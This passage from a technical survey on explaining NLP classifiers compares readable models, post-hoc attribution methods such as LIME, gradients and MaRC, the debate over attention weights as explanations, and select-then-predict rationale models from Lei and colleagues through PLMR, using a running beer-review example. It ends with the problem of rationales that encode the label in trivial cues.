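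Rudin argues that for decisions such as bail and parole, developers should build models like this instead of explaining black boxes. Her main reason is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would be a simpler version of the model and could replace it. Even an explanation that always matches the model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An approximation of it could reproduce its predictions from race, which would wrongly suggest that the model predicted an arrest because the defendant is black. Rudin thinks ProPublica journalists made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

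She adds that a complicated model is easy to misuse. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers per person, so if clerks mistype one per cent of them, over half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see this omission at once if the model were public. She denies that readable models must be less accurate, since the rule list had error rates similar to COMPAS's on data from Broward County, Florida.

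The rule list's match with COMPAS is not evidence that it would match a neural network. COMPAS is secret, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her general claim about accuracy mostly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, and a beer review doesn't come with such features. Lei and colleagues trained a linear model on 260,000 reviews, using single words and word pairs as features. Its mean squared error was 0.0154, a typical error of 0.6 stars, compared with just under half a star for their neural network.

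The linear model was not readable either, since it had 2.5 million parameters compared with the network's 323,000. Two years before Rudin, Lipton objected that linear models and rule lists are not inherently interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short list of weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age. Lipton also warned against giving up accuracy for transparency without good reason, since patients' health matters more than their doctors' trust in a model.

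Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two newsgroup classifiers and found that the one with higher accuracy on the validation set was much worse, which people could see from the words it relied on. Rudin similarly concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed that a medical network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the equipment. Her argument is therefore strongest when someone has to defend a decision about one person, and weaker when developers are looking for faults.

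Research on readable models continues, mostly outside text. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts them by Lipton's three forms of transparency. Its experiments limit the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable, so evidently not every decision tree is readable.

### Scores for the words of a finished model

If the model is too large to read, one can leave it unchanged and estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The brewery from the previous section has a full-text model that gives the review "pours a lovely amber color but smells faintly of cardboard" an appearance rating of 0.4. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two words affect this model. It predicts 0.5 with neither word, 0.8 with "lovely" alone, 0.3 with "cardboard" alone, and 0.4 with both.

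LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, requires only the ability to run the model. It deletes random words from the review, records the prediction for each damaged copy, and repeats this thousands of times. It then fits a simple model $g$, which assigns each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is what the brewery's model predicts for copy $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

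If the four distinct cases in the example count equally, "lovely" gets a weight of +0.20 and "cardboard" −0.30. If a copy counts half as much for each of the two words it lacks, the weights become +0.17 and −0.33. The brewery learns that the remark about smell lowered the appearance rating, which is the fault it was looking for. It does not learn that "lovely" adds 0.3 alone but only 0.1 next to "cardboard", because a sum of separate weights cannot show how one word's effect depends on another.

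Input gradients use the derivative of the prediction instead. The four predictions above fit the formula

$$f(a, c) = 0.5 + 0.3a - 0.2c - 0.2ac,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are 1 if "lovely" and "cardboard" are present and 0 if they are not. At the actual review, where both are 1, the derivative is $0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1$ for "lovely" and $-0.2 - 0.2 = -0.4$ for "cardboard". In a real network each word is a vector with many entries, and the program has to combine their derivatives into one score. This takes a single pass backwards through the network, whereas LIME needs thousands of predictions. Even so, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

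So "lovely" contributes 0.20, 0.17 or 0.10, and all three figures are calculated correctly. LIME averages over many copies of the review with words removed, while the gradient describes a tiny change to the review itself. If a review calls a beer both "lovely" and "gorgeous", and either word is enough for the highest rating, the prediction may hardly respond to a tiny change in one of them, in which case the gradient gives both words scores near zero. LIME's changes can instead be too large. Many of its copies are fragments such as "pours but of" that no reviewer would write, and the model's predictions for them may mean little. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook.

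A more recent approach searches for the best mask directly. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, apply it to a classifier that somebody has already trained, unlike their self-training model, which learns to classify and to produce masks together. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

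$$\tilde{x} = \lambda \cdot x + (1 - \lambda) \cdot b,$$

where $b$ is a row of padding tokens that the classifier has learned to ignore. It adjusts the mask until $\tilde{x}$ still gets the right class and the complement, with the mask reversed, does not. Penalties favour short masks and similar values for neighbouring words, so the result looks like a highlighted passage. In effect, this is a rationale for a model that nobody trained to give one.

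Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews, using a BERT classifier trained with class labels but no human-marked evidence. MaRC's masks overlapped with human annotators' marks somewhat better than LIME's or the gradient's, with F1 scores of 0.473, 0.436 and 0.435. (F1 combines precision with the share of the marked words that a method finds.) LIME and the gradient nearly tied on this measure but differed greatly in how well they identified the words the classifier needed. Deleting LIME's highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.29 for the gradient's and 0.52 for MaRC's. Shapley value sampling, which adds the words in random order and credits each with the change it causes, reached 0.73 but overlapped less with the human marks. All the competing methods date from 2017 or earlier, so the test doesn't establish that MaRC is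 the best available. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

### Weights on vectors that are not words

Attention seems to make all this unnecessary, because the model already computes a weight for every word. Anyone can colour the words by weight and get something that looks like a rationale. In the models at issue, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, as in Lei and colleagues' selector, and its summary at word $t$ is called a hidden state, $h_t$. The model then computes

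$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha),$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. The weight $\alpha_t$ is exactly the share of $h_t$ in the average. But $h_t$ is not word $t$. It also contains information about the words before and after it. If the weights are held fixed, the effect of word $s$ on the average is

$$\frac{\partial h_\alpha}{\partial x_s} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s}.$$

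If each $h_t$ depended only on its own word, all terms except $t = s$ would be zero, and $\alpha_s$ would measure how much word $s$ enters the average. In a recurrent network, the other terms remain. Suppose "color" has a weight of 0.9 and "cardboard" a weight of zero, but the hidden state at "color" carries half the information about "cardboard". "Cardboard" then enters the average with a strength of 0.45, although the coloured text leaves it uncoloured.

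Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found this pattern in practice. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, the average was 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simple model that processes each word separately. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, the recurrent network's agreement was about 0.1. Gradients matched the effect of deleting a word much better than attention did, though Jain and Wallace do not regard gradients as the truth about a model.

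Jain and Wallace's other experiments changed the attention weights and left everything else in place. For one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste", but they could move the attention to "was" and get the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the prediction by 0.006. In every dataset, they searched for very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. They argue that if two sets of weights lead to the same prediction, we can't claim that either shows why the model made it. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

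Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients but object to the altered weights. The model's own attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace's altered weights do not. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, the prediction. It would be surprising if no alternative existed, and finding one does not make the original explanation false.

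Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole rival models to match the original's predictions while making their attention differ from the original's. On film reviews, one rival was as accurate as the original, and its attention differed by 0.41 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69. This showed that a coherent model could have quite different attention, although the rivals could not reach the extremes that Jain and Wallace had found without losing the match in predictions.

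They also checked whether attention improved the predictions. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score on the hockey and baseball messages fell only from 0.94 to 0.93, so tests on that dataset give little evidence for or against attention as an explanation. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. They also repeated the training from different random starting points. In the cases without diabetes, the attention varied a good deal between runs, which makes the altered weights there less surprising.

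Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention comes from a simpler classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. They gave it fixed weights from different sources. On film reviews its F1 score was 0.86 with equal weights, 0.89 with weights it learned itself, 0.91 with the original model's attention and 0.70 with a rival model's attention. The original attention evidently contains information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the original model relied on those words, because the test measures only how well another classifier performs with the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should hesitate to use attention, so the two papers are closer on this point than their titles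 suggest.

Later results suggest that the answer also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such rivals for question answering and language inference but failed to obtain different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also trained the model to predict hidden words. On newsgroup messages, making the attention weights equal then lowered performance by 76 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary model. The effect was much smaller on other data.

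*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerns recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention mechanisms, and each layer further mixes information from different words, so the problem with $h_t$ should be at least as serious. Consistent with this, Brinner and Zarrieß found that raw attention in an image Transformer did worse than mask optimisation at finding the parts of an image that the classifier needed.

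### Explanations in sentences

A free-text explanation can state how the evidence bears on the prediction, but like the trained justifications that Jacovi and Goldberg consider, it may only sound right. Lipton raises the same doubt about a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes the first model's strategy. He compares this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" when their real reason was race or gender.

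Training an explanation and a prediction together does not ensure that the prediction depends on the explanation. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) classify attention, generated sentences and extracted rationales as joint methods, unlike gradient scores, which are computed afterwards. But although attention is trained with the prediction, a word with no attention weight can still decide the outcome. Joint training can also make a generated sentence and a label agree without making either depend on the other. The same doubt applies to the explanations that large language models now write of their own answers.

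### What exclusion adds

In a select-then-predict model the guarantee comes from the way the parts are connected. With selector $m_s$ and predictor $m_p$ as before, for any two texts $x$ and $x'$,

$$m_s(x) \odot x = m_s(x') \odot x' \;\Rightarrow\; m(x) = m(x').$$

Two texts with the same selected words in the same positions get the same prediction, whatever else they contain. Lei and colleagues describe their method as a type of attention, but it avoids the problem with hidden states because the predictor reads the selected words themselves. If it received the selector's hidden state for "color" instead of the word, that state could also contain information about "cardboard", and the guarantee would be lost. Jain and Wallace recommend this kind of hard selection for the same reason and call the selected inputs "by construction responsible" for the output.

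The selected words are responsible for the prediction only as a group, however. The predictor may give every review containing "amber" a 0.75 and ignore "lovely" and "color". A short rationale makes this easier to investigate. Three words have eight subsets, so the brewery could run the predictor on all of them, while the full ten-word review has 1,024. The 19-word rationales in the real beer experiment have over 500,000 subsets each, so one would have to sample them, as LIME does.

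Even a complete list of those predictions would not show how the predictor arrives at them. Rudin's complaint about image highlights applies here. She shows a picture of a dog with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" highlighted, and the two highlights look essentially the same. Similarly, a model might select the passage about a film's "numerous flaws", which annotators had marked as evidence for opposite verdicts. The label would show which verdict the model reached, but not how it got there from those words.

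A word outside the rationale can also influence the prediction indirectly, by changing what the selector chooses. If "cardboard" became "roses", the selector might pick "amber color" instead of "lovely amber color", and the rating might drop from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the predictor received neither "cardboard" nor "roses". The brewery can therefore rule out that "cardboard" lowered the rating directly, but not that it influenced which praise the predictor received.

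By Lipton's standards, these models are not simulatable, and their training is not guaranteed to find a unique solution. Only the mask is decomposable, because each of its entries has a plain meaning and an exact effect. The models therefore fall between his two categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation, which he did not consider absolute.

### Testing the claim to be interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose three levels at which to test whether the mask helps anybody. Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it, for example by predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal substitute,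 such as the number of rules, instead of running experiments with people. It is cheap, but the substitute first needs support from experiments with people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim mention Lei and colleagues among those who evaluate interpretability through an application. By their own definitions, though, the beer test was functionally grounded, because nobody used the rationales for a task and brevity substituted for interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues ran human-grounded tests, one level higher, in which non-experts used LIME to choose the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one. For attention, Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments on people's trust and reliance. They considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it does not work as an explanation. Application-grounded tests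 are rare in research on language, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), because they take a long time and apply to only one use.

The table compares the families by what they can promise before anyone runs such a test.

| Family | What the user sees | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists and sparse linear models | The whole model | The user can recompute any prediction, provided the model is short | Hard optimisation and expert work on the features; on raw text, probably accuracy |
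| Post-hoc attribution (LIME, gradients, mask optimisation) | A score for each word, or a mask | The existing model and its predictions stay as they are; the scores are estimates that vary with the method | From one backward pass to several minutes per text |
| Attention weights | A weight at each word | The weight is the exact share of a hidden state, but not of the word | Almost nothing beyond the prediction |
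| Free-text explanations | A sentence that can state how the evidence bears on the label | Nothing about what influenced the prediction | Often human-written explanations for training; hard to check |
| Select-then-predict models | The words that the predictor received | Unselected words cannot reach the predictor, though they can affect the selection | A new model, less stable training and usually a little accuracy |

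## How have later methods changed the training and the objective?

Select-then-predict models are harder to train than ordinary classifiers, and much of the work since 2016 has tried to make training more stable. Other researchers have questioned the 2016 objective, because a selector can score well on it and still pick the wrong words.

### A choice with a gradient

Lei and colleagues needed REINFORCE because a mask of sampled zeros and ones gives the selector no usable derivative. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the zero or one with a number in between that changes whenever the probability does. For each word, the program draws two random numbers $g_1$ and $g_0$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes

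$$z_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} + g_1 - g_0}{\tau}\right).$$

Rounding $z_t$ to zero or one would give the selector's original draw, which is one with probability $p_t$. The temperature $\tau$ determines how close $z_t$ is to zero or one. Suppose "amber" has a probability of 0.30 and the difference between the two random numbers is 1.2. The mask value is 0.587 at a temperature of 1 and 0.97 at 0.1. If the probability rises to 0.31 and the random numbers stay the same, the mask value at a temperature of 1 rises to 0.599. The loss changes smoothly with the mask value, so ordinary gradient descent works. Each word also gets its own derivative of the loss, instead of sharing a single loss with the whole mask.

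Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found REINFORCE unstable and used this method instead, with a shortened formula containing one noise term. The method's drawback is that $z_t$ never quite reaches zero. During training, "cardboard" may enter the predictor at a strength of 0.03, so the predictor can learn from traces of words it will not receive after training.

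Bastings and colleagues wanted a variable that has a usable derivative and still takes the values zero and one exactly. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two values, $a$ and $b$. The selector computes both for every word. The program then draws a uniform random number $u$ and calculates

$$k = \big(1 - (1 - u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

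With $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, the middle step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For $a = b = 0.5$, about 16 per cent of draws end at exactly 0 and 21 per cent at exactly 1. Training can use the prediction error to adjust $a$ and $b$ through the remaining draws, which lie between 0 and 1.

When the trained model makes a prediction, it chooses the most likely outcome for each word, which can be zero, one, or something in between. If the outcome is in between, the model multiplies the word by an average value, so a word can reach the predictor in a weakened form. Bastings and colleagues rightly count every such word as selected, since only an exact zero keeps a word out.

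Their variables also give direct control of the rationale's length. The probability that a word's value is exactly zero has a simple formula, so the program can compute the expected number of selected words without sampling:

$$R = \sum_t \big(1 - P(z_t = 0)\big).$$

Bastings and colleagues set a target for $R$ instead of trying out fixed penalties. Training raises the penalty while $R$ is above the target and lowers it while $R$ is below. Their precision was 98.1 per cent for appearance, with 13 per cent of the words selected, and 96.8 per cent for smell and 89.8 per cent for palate, with 7 per cent selected for each. They also ran their own version of the 2016 method at the same lengths, and the gain over it was large only for palate, at about nine points.

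### A penalty with a target

Paranjape and colleagues also replace the length penalty. They begin with the information bottleneck, a principle on which a good summary of a text retains much information about the label and little about everything else. Their model selects whole sentences, and its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\theta_j \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

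The first term is the prediction error, where $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. In the second, $\theta_j$ is the probability of selecting sentence $j$, $\pi$ is a target such as 0.1, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta \,\|\, \pi) = \theta \log \frac{\theta}{\pi} + (1 - \theta) \log \frac{1 - \theta}{1 - \pi}.$$

With a target of 0.1, the penalty for a sentence is zero when its selection probability is 0.1, 0.51 when it is 0.5, and 1.76 when it is 0.9. The penalty is also 0.11 at a probability of zero, so an empty mask is now penalized, whereas its penalty was zero under the 2016 method. The total is lowest when every sentence has a probability of 0.1, regardless of content, so only the prediction error trains the model to select one sentence over another.

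Paranjape and colleagues compared this objective with the older length penalty, using BERT in all models and the same share of sentences in each. On film reviews, the F1 score of the predictions was 84.0 with the new objective, 78.6 with the length penalty and 91.0 with the full text. They also tried a simple change to the old penalty, so that it stops penalizing a rationale once it is down to the target length. This raised the score to 81.8, more than half of the new objective's improvement over the old penalty. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the change made almost no difference (83.3, against 83.1 for the old penalty and 84.7 for the new objective).

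They then gave the model human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training examples, and they report that this closes the gap to the full-text model. The gap nearly closes on FEVER (88.8 against 89.5) and on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC (66.4 against 66.8). On film reviews, the score rose only to 85.4, well below the full-text model's 91.0.

### Selecting first, training the predictor afterwards

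All these methods still train the selector and the predictor together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) trains them separately, using a three-step method called FRESH.

1. A support model learns to classify the full texts. It then assigns each word a score, from its attention weights or its gradients.
2. A simple rule turns the scores into a rationale. It keeps either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the unbroken stretch of $k$ words with the highest total.
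3. A new predictor, which has never read a full text, learns to classify from the rationales alone.

No step involves a random mask, so the method needs neither REINFORCE nor a substitute for it. It can also use attention weights, even though they are doubtful as explanations. If the support model gives "amber" a high score for no good reason, the rationale may be poor, but the new predictor still receives only the words in it. That guarantee does not extend to the support model. The brewery could use its existing full-text classifier to score the words, but the rationales would explain the new predictor's ratings, not the old classifier's 0.4.

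Separate training also has a drawback, because it does not use the predictor's errors to adjust the selection. It will not replace "amber color" with "lovely amber", even if the predictor would do better with "lovely amber".

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets. They set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales for datasets that had them and to 20 per cent of the text for the others, and held every method to that length. The table gives macro F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. For FRESH and the 2016 method, it shows the best variant on each dataset.

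| Dataset | Task | Share of text | Full text | 2016 method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | Outcome of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies | Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

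FRESH does better than the 2016 method on four datasets and slightly worse on AGNews, where an article's topic is probably clear from a few words however they are chosen. On film reviews and MultiRC, it scores within a point of a model given the full text. It scores nine points lower than that model on SST, whose sentences average 17 words, so a rationale has only about three.

The comparison gives FRESH some advantages that the table doesn't show. There were four variants of FRESH to choose from and only two of the 2016 method. On MultiRC, FRESH beat the 2016 method only with gradient scores; with attention scores it got 0.63. Jain and colleagues also found that the older models tended to select everything or nothing, and at test time they cut these models' rationales to length. This may have hurt a predictor that had trained on longer or shorter selections.

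The difference in stability is clearer. On SST, the 2016 method's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over runs with different random starting points, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The older method's best run therefore beat every run of FRESH, but a developer could not count on getting it. Jain and colleagues also tried 20 penalty settings for the 2016 method, and in many cases the selection never reached the desired length. Bastings and colleagues' model scored 0.60 on SST, worse than both. Jain and colleagues trained only the top layers of BERT and suspect that setting words to zero may harm training under this condition, so their set-up may partly explain the low score.

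Another experiment added human-marked rationales for 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the training texts. FRESH can use these if a trained network, rather than a fixed rule, selects the evidence. On Evidence Inference, the human marks improved FRESH's predictions slightly and those of the 2016 method considerably, though the 2016 method had more room to improve. Neither method improved on MultiRC.

### Cues that merely accompany the label

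Better training only helps if the objective favours the right words. For classification, the usual objective amounts to maximising the mutual information between rationale and label,

$$I(Y; R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

which is the amount by which the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. The first term depends only on the data. The second is the lowest prediction loss that any predictor could reach from the rationale, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, show. A selector that lowers a well-trained predictor's loss therefore raises the mutual information.

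This formula does not distinguish the reason for a label from something that tends to occur with it. Because the beer ratings are correlated, a remark about smell may carry more information about the appearance rating than a remark about appearance does. For example, many reviewers write that a beer is amber without saying whether they like the color, but few mention a smell of cardboard without meaning it as a criticism.

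In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and Yu (2025) demonstrate the overlap by training a classifier on appearance alone and finding that it could also predict the smell and palate labels. Lei and colleagues' remedy, choosing the training reviews carefully, works only where each aspect has its own rating.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020), by Chang and colleagues, uses a different kind of extra information. It supposes that the training data come from several environments, such as different websites or periods, and that accidental correlations vary between them while the real evidence stays equally informative. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) writes the condition as

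$$H(Y \mid R, E) = H(Y \mid R),$$

where $E$ is the environment. Once someone has read the rationale, learning where the text came from should not help them predict the label.

To illustrate the condition, suppose that half the reviews come from one website and half from another, and that positive and negative appearance labels are equally common on both. A remark about looks indicates the correct label in 85 per cent of reviews on either site. A remark about smell does so in 95 per cent of reviews on the first site and 80 per cent on the second, or 87.5 per cent overall. The last column gives the uncertainty that remains when the reader also knows the site. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit.

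| Rationale | Correct label | Uncertainty, site unknown | Uncertainty, site known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about looks | 85% | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Remark about smell | 87.5% | 0.544 | 0.504 |

Maximising mutual information selects the remark about smell, because it leaves less uncertainty. But knowing the site reduces that uncertainty by another 0.04 bits, which violates the condition. The remark about looks satisfies the condition.

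To find such differences, the method trains two predictors, one that receives only the rationale and one that also receives the environment. The selector must keep both the first predictor's loss and the gap between the two losses small. In the example, the penalty on the gap must be weighted at least 1.7 times as heavily as the loss for the selector to choose the remark about looks. If smell agreed with appearance equally often on both sites, the gap would be zero and no penalty on it could steer the selector away from smell. The method therefore needs environments that differ in the correlation one wants to remove.

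*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reprints Chang and colleagues' results for both methods on beer reviews, with rationales of identical length. For appearance, with about 16 per cent of the words selected, the 2016 method had a precision of 13.5 per cent and invariant rationalization 58.0. Invariant rationalization also did better on smell, with an F1 of 42.6 against 34.3, and on palate, with 48.0 against 21.6. Lei and colleagues had reported a precision of 96.3 per cent for the 2016 method on appearance at nearly the same length, but they had chosen their training reviews, whereas Chang and colleagues used reviews with the correlations left in. Other settings may differ too, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the original success came from the choice of data.

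Huang and colleagues propose another addition to the objective. They first train a teacher model on the full text, then train the predictor to predict the true label from the rationale and to produce outputs similar to the teacher's. The predictor's internal features must also have a similar distribution whether its input is the rationale or the whole review. With about 16 per cent of the text selected, their F1 for appearance was 56.4, slightly above invariant rationalization's 53.5. The comparison is uneven because they built on a model whose selector receives the correct label as well as the text.

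### Evidence that the loss no longer rewards

Liu and colleagues raise a different objection to mutual information: it gives little reason to complete a rationale that is already half right. Their example is a comment with the phrases "The food is very delicious" and "and I like it very much". Either one settles that the comment is positive, so once the selector has found the first, the second hardly lowers the loss. In symbols, the information in the second phrase $R_2$, given the first phrase $R_1$, can be much smaller than its information alone:

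$$I(Y; R_2 \mid R_1) < I(Y; R_2).$$

They checked this on beer reviews with a trained predictor, replacing varying proportions of the words in human-marked rationales with random words from the same review. Accuracy rose and the loss fell as the proportion of correct words increased to about 60 per cent, but both changed much more slowly beyond that. In contrast, the length of the vector with which the network represents the rationale grew faster as the proportion increased.

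Liu and colleagues explain this with a property of trained networks. A network's weights tend to respond to only some directions of an input vector, mainly those the network has learned to use. For example, if a network passes on the first of two numbers and drops the second, the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equally long, but their outputs have lengths 0.9 and 0.1. A short output therefore suggests that the network has not learned to use the input.

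Their method, N2R, therefore trains the selector to minimise

$$-\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(R) \rVert_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(R)$ is the predictor's internal representation of the rationale. The predictor still learns from the labels, and the usual penalties still limit the rationale's length. With recurrent networks and about 15 per cent of the words for every method, F1 for appearance rose from 66.5 with the 2016 objective to 72.7, and to 75.2 when they combined the two objectives. For smell, N2R reached 68.7 against 65.8, but the older method's scores varied so much between runs that this difference means little. On hotel reviews the gains were 1.8 points for service and 4.2 for cleanliness.

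N2R addresses missing evidence, but it is less clear whether it would help with wrong evidence. If the predictor has learned to judge appearance from remarks about smell, its representation should respond strongly to those remarks, and training would then push the selector to pick more of them.

### Why BERT made the rationales worse

In 2020, FRESH and the model by Paranjape and colleagues already used BERT. But with Lei and colleagues' joint training, replacing the recurrent networks with BERT made the rationales worse. For the smell aspect, Yuan and Yu report a rationale F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers, and 32.0 with BERT.

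Yuan and Yu attribute this to the way a Transformer mixes information between words at every layer. They found that the differences between word vectors within a text shrink sharply in the final layer, so a selector that uses those vectors can hardly distinguish "amber" from "a". They also found that in 12 to 70 per cent of test reviews, depending on the thresholds for "few" and "many", the BERT model predicted the right label from a rationale with few of the marked words and many function words or punctuation marks.

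Yuan and Yu's remedy, PLMR, splits one BERT model in two. The first seven of its twelve layers, where the vectors for different words are still distinct, drop irrelevant words in two stages. The remaining layers make the prediction and are also trained on the full text. In their formulas, the predictor receives only the selected words. But if the later layers actually receive the earlier layers' vectors, as they normally do in BERT, those vectors could carry information about the dropped words, and there would be no guarantee that those words had no effect on the prediction.

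The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human marks on beer reviews. All models use BERT.

| Method | Share of words | Appearance | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 10% | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| Invariant rationalization | 10% | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Causal rationalization (2023) | 10% | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| N2R | 10.8% and 10.0% | 49.9 | 57.6 |
| PLMR | 10% | 56.8 | 64.0 |

The rationale lengths match almost exactly, which matters because length limits the possible F1 score. People marked 18.5 per cent of the words for appearance, so a rationale containing 10 per cent of the words can find at most about 54 per cent of the marked ones, and its F1 cannot exceed roughly 70. At 15 per cent, the maximum is about 90. N2R's scores of 49.9 with BERT and 72.7 with a recurrent network are therefore not comparable.

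The table is not a fair comparison, even at equal length, because both 2025 papers copied the first three rows from the paper on causal rationalization and tuned only their own models. Yuan and Yu's figures also vary within their paper. They separately compared PLMR with recurrent models, with each method selecting about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the words. There, PLMR scored 70.0 on appearance at 10.4 per cent, which differs from its score in the table by far more than the slight difference in length could explain. At 20 per cent, PLMR reached 89.0, against 82.6 for the best recurrent model. Larger language models added little, with BERT-large scoring 88.3.

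The 2016 method's results vary even more from paper to paper. With recurrent networks, its F1 for appearance is 12.3 with 15.8 per cent of words selected in Huang and colleagues' table, and 66.5 with 14.7 per cent selected in Liu and colleagues'. The papers use different training reviews and settings, so one can't rank two methods by how much each improved on the 2016 method.

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid part of this problem by running all the methods themselves, using the same pretrained model and selecting as many words per text as people had marked. On film reviews, their self-training model reached an F1 of 0.544 for agreement with the human marks. The 2016 method with BERT reached 0.508, and a network trained on human marks reached 0.626. Three later select-then-predict methods, which were meant to improve on the 2016 method, scored lower than it did, between 0.376 and 0.486. The self-training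 model also classified reviews better than the 2016 method, scoring 0.975 against 0.930, but its classifier reads the entire review.

The gap was wider on abstracts from invasion biology, where the task is to decide which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. The self-training model scored 0.416 for agreement, compared with 0.270 for the 2016 method and 0.222 for randomly chosen words. An abstract can address several hypotheses. The self-training model marks separate evidence for each, while the 2016 method produces one rationale for all of them. This may explain much of the difference.

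## Can the selected words carry the answer in code?

Suppose a selector can tell from the full text whether a review is positive. It could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. A predictor that has learned this rule can always infer the correct label from the word's position, but the selected words don't explain the label. Yu and colleagues describe this toy case in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and call the failure degeneration. The rationale encodes the label in something trivial, such as position or punctuation, and leaves out the words that justify that label.

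Such a rationale is as compact as possible, and it is also sufficient. In the formula for sufficiency, $p(Y \mid R)$ is the probability of the label given that the selector picked this word, which can differ from the probability given that the review contains the word. For example, the selector's choice of "the" can be evidence for a label even though the word's presence is not, because nearly every review contains "the".

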